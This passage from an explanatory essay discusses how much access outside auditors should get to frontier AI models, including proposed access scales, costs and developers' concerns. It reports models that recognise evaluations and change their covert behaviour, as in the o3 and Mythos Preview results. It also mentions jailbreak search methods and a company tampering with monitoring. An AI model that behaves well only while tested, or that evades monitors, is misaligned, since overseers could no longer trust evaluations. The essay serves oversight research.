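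Researchers planted nearly all of these faults, usually through brief additional training. Such training can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which may make looking inside seem more effective than it would be for a fault that developed gradually. No experiment has yet compared teams with different levels of access on a frontier model whose faults nobody knew in advance.

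## How much access should auditors get?

Researchers on both sides of this debate agree that an auditor must at least be able to query the model, but disagree about when an auditor needs more. In January 2026, two groups of researchers each proposed a scale of access levels, one for tests of a model's dangerous abilities and the other for audits of whole companies. Developers have accepted some deeper access but worry about stolen weights, copied models, trade secrets, users' privacy and delayed releases. Secure arrangements can largely prevent the theft of weights but tend to make delays worse.

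### Is black-box access enough?

The current debate began in January 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, developers gave outside auditors little else. Google had defended black-box audits in 2021 while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as studying its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

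No auditor can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks of. Suppose an auditor sends the hacking model 3,000 typical requests for help with a cyberattack, and it refuses them all. The auditor can be 95% confident that the model would help with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests. If the model receives a million, it could still help about 1,000 times. Attackers also keep looking for a request that works instead of sending typical ones.

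An auditor with the weights can search for that request more efficiently, by calculating how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer. This can produce attacks that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to think of. The developer's own code helps too, because without it an auditor could spend weeks or months working out the right settings for fine-tuning a large model.

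However, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people without access to either model's internals. They used an open model's internals to find attacks, then tried them on the closed models. Casper and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence for white-box methods, but it also means that outsiders can get part of the benefit without the developer's weights.

Cen and Alur, writing later in 2024, call black-box access the necessary minimum. They accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. A black-box test still works after a developer changes the model's architecture, and auditors can use the same test on many products. They also warn that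 more access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the product.

A standard test makes sense for hiring software because many vendors sell it and auditors ask the same question about each product. Only a few companies build frontier models, so auditors can study each model separately.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur work out when an auditor needs more than black-box access by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor presumes either that the model complies with a rule or that it doesn't, and changes that view only if the evidence is strong enough. They write the rule as *g(f)* ≤ 0, where *f* is the model. If a law allowed hiring software a gap of at most 5 percentage points between men and women, *g(f)* would be the size of the gap minus 5 points.

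Suppose the auditor has 100 applications from each group and measures a gap of 12 points, with a standard error of about 6. The gap is 7 points over the limit of 5, or about 1.2 standard errors, and the auditor would need about 1.6 to keep the chance of wrongly finding a violation to 5%. The vendor therefore passes if the law presumes that software complies, but fails if the law presumes that it doesn't, because a measured gap of 12 points is no evidence that the true gap is below 5.

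A vendor that is presumed compliant has a reason to share as little data as possible, while one that has to prove compliance has a reason to share more. For example, with 10,000 applications from each group, a measured gap of 3 points would be enough to prove that the true gap is below 5 points.

Something similar could apply to a frontier developer that refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses without an adequate reason. But a developer might never be able to prove that a model is harmless, since no number of clean tests can show that it will never help with an attack. A law that put the burden of proof on developers would have to set an acceptable level of risk.

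### Three levels for testing a model

Charnock and colleagues designed three access levels to make the EU Code of Practice's call for "appropriate" access more concrete. The levels cover what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer explains about it, and how long the evaluation can take. Each level includes the access in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
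|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how well its filters work, and brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on any data; see output probabilities and the filters' responses | How the model connects to tools, and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
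| AL3 | See and change its internal activity; fine-tune it towards a goal the evaluator defines; inspect the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

With AL1 access to the hacking model, an evaluator could ask a version without safeguards to break into a practice hospital network. If the model failed, the evaluator could offer only basic assurance, because the model might have succeeded in a better test. With AL2 access, the evaluator could fine-tune the model on successful break-ins and see whether it improved, which would give a more reliable estimate of the most it can do. With AL3 access, the evaluator could also look inside the model for signs that it was holding back, and compare the results with the developer's own transcripts. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to produce the most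 accurate estimates.

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 might suit a very large jump in ability, especially if the release decision depends on the audit's result. The hacking model is much better at breaking into networks than its predecessors, so its audit would need at least AL2. They consider AL2 clearly achievable for frontier companies.

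AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum testing time, although Charnock and colleagues also say that evaluators with AL1 access don't have enough time to design their own tests. Even 20 business days would be more than evaluators often get now. The Code describes that period as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

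The access level that counts as state of the art under the Code will also change as companies change what they offer. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model, so they placed AL3 beyond the state of the art. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire study what happens inside its models during training. If more companies make such agreements, a developer that offers only AL2 will find it harder to claim it is using the state of the art.

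### Four levels for auditing a company

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how far the public can rely on an auditor's conclusions about a whole company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which also build on each other.

| Level | What the auditor sees | How long | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, with reasoning text and output scores; some documents and key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Deliberate concealment, or staff who don't follow written policy |
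| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems; some training data; incident and decision records; staff from several departments | Months | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own rule for releasing the model | Secret training runs, or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; the training data; records of computing use; all relevant staff and messages about safety | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
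| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuously | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even if it had tried to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

In an AAL-1 audit of the hacking model, the auditor would mostly have to take the company's word for how it built and tested the model. An AAL-2 auditor would check that customers were getting the same model, repeat some of the company's tests, and interview the people who approved the release. An AAL-3 auditor should also be able to find a more capable version that only the company's staff used. An AAL-4 auditor should be able to find that version even if the company had tried to hide it.

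Brundage and colleagues focus on the company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. The public version of the hacking model might have excellent filters while an internal version has none. The developer might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might protect its website well but its weights badly, so that a thief could steal the weights and run the model without filters. They therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire when important facts change.

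An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. For the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AAL-2 audit. Someone other than the company would have to pay for an AAL-3 audit.

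Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither of the higher levels was feasible when they wrote, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon. They suggest AAL-4 could be used to check whether the United States and China were keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

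The levels on the two scales don't match. An evaluator with AL3 access could study the hacking model's internals for five weeks and produce excellent evidence about that model. But the evaluator might still not know whether the company had trained a more dangerous one, so the work might provide only limited assurance about the company. The lower levels also differ, since an AAL-1 auditor would see output scores that AL1 doesn't include.

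### Testing for loss of control

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued for white-box access in tests for loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Evaluators testing for this danger check whether a model would deceive people or resist oversight. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

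When Apollo and OpenAI removed passages from o3's reasoning text in which the model considered whether it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic found signs that its Mythos Preview model had recognised a test without writing this down in 6.5% of cases. The model did write it down in 0.8% of cases.

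Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need at least:

- the raw reasoning text
- permission to fine-tune the model
- versions with fewer safeguards
- the relevant tools
- the model's internal activity

Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works equally well. For example, if the developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

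This evidence supports some of these requests better than others. The o3 experiment involved editing only the model's reasoning text, so it doesn't show that evaluators need access to the model's internal activity. The Mythos figures support that request more directly, but they come from a developer's own tools, and other experiments have found that such tools can be unreliable. Apollo Research also specialises in detecting deception by AI, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

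A developer could meet one of the requests without revealing much by keeping the model's internal activity on its own servers and giving the evaluator a switch that suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. The evaluator would then have to trust that the switch worked as described.

Giving outside testers the same access as a developer's own testers is a simple rule that would still work as testing methods change. But under that rule alone, a developer that did little testing of its own would not have to give outsiders much access. That is a good reason to combine the rule with a list of minimum access, as Apollo Research does.

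### What developers could lose

**Theft of the weights** is the easiest worry to address, because the weights can stay with the developer. Some internal data could still let an auditor reconstruct them, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to a specific request and having someone else rule on the objection. They compare on-site audits with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities, which are carried out by more than 300 inspectors.

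**Copying a model through its outputs** doesn't require access to the weights, as Goyal and colleagues note. Any customer can attempt it once the model is on sale, so an auditor with the same access adds little risk. Access to hidden reasoning text or an unreleased model adds more risk. The developer can limit the number of queries, but this also limits what the auditor can measure. An enclave that releases only a score protects the outputs better, as long as both sides can agree on the test in advance.

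**Trade secrets** are harder to protect because an auditor can't forget what they have read. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. But auditors add to that risk, and Casper and colleagues doubt that companies could enforce confidentiality as well with auditors as with employees unless the law helped.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. The members of a clean team can read confidential material but stay out of decisions in which it could give them an unfair advantage. For example, an auditor who had read OpenAI's training methods might stay off audits of Anthropic for a time. They also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor would then need a way to check that the summary hadn't left out anything important.

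**Users' privacy** is at risk when an auditor examines records of real conversations. If the auditor only needs to know how often the hacking model helped with an attack, the developer can let them run a search on its servers and see only the total. If the auditor has to read the conversations, removing names helps, but people often reveal who they are in other ways. Privacy law may also restrict what the developer can share.

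**Delay** is the concern that secure arrangements address least well, because they take staff time themselves. A longer evaluation can also postpone a release. If the developer keeps training the model during those 20 business days, the auditor's results may no longer apply to the version that goes on sale. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving time with common standards and a single contact person. Starting the audit during training would also help. But some delay is unavoidable if auditors are to find dangerous faults before release and developers are to fix them.

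Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting a real secret or avoiding scrutiny. But developers' limits on access are evidently negotiable. For its risk report of February to March 2026, METR got more direct access to non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI than in earlier outside evaluations.

### A few insiders or many outsiders?

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from one in which a few embedded evaluators see a great deal to one in which many auditors see less but have more independence. Developers prefer to give deep access to only a few teams because each additional team increases the risk of a leak. In a hypothetical case where each team with deep access has a 1% chance of leaking a major secret in a year, the chance that at least one of ten teams does so is almost 10%.

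Having more auditors can also make finding a fault more likely. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault, and each of ten outside teams has a 15% chance. If the outside teams work independently, there is an 80% chance that at least one will find it. The chance would be lower if they used similar tests, and all ten would miss the fault if the only evidence was in the company's internal records.

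An outsider who tests a public chatbot also has no special access to lose. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that embedded evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

Embedded teams and outsiders could check each other's work. An embedded team might use the hacking model's internals to find a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Once the developer had fixed the weakness, the team could publish the prompt, and outsiders could try it on the old version and on other companies' models. The developer would have to keep the old version available, which Charnock and colleagues also recommend so that others can repeat an evaluation. Outsiders couldn't check a finding about a private meeting or a missing document this way, but a second embedded team could. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues call for several teams, each chosen independently.

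### Matching access to the question

Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify the access, data and computing power that an auditor needs for each purpose. Their experiments support this, since access to internals added little to estimates of bias but a lot to the detection of false outputs. The running examples in this debate would need very different access:

| The auditor's question | What the auditor mainly needs |
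|---|---|
| Does the hiring software favour men? | Many outputs |
| Could the hacking model break into a hospital's network? | A version without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and several weeks |
| Does the model behave differently during tests? | Reasoning text, internal activity and records of ordinary use |
| Did the company follow its own release policy? | Internal records and private interviews |

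When access depends on the audit question, whoever chooses the question controls the access. The seven questions that OpenAI agreed with investigators after the Hugging Face attack did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor also may not know what to ask before seeing some of the evidence, which is the weakness of the EU's last-resort rule for notified bodies.

One solution is to give auditors a fixed minimum level of access and the right to request more. An evaluator of the hacking model might start with AL2 access and notice that the model fails a task an earlier version could do. The evaluator could then ask to see the model's internal activity to find out whether it was deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over such requests quickly. A dispute that lasts ten business days would use up half of a 20-day evaluation.

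More access can't make up for a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the specific settings evaluators tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less certain as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together. An auditor with access to the weights could learn exactly how the hacking model attacks a practice network and still not know what a thousand copies would do on the internet.
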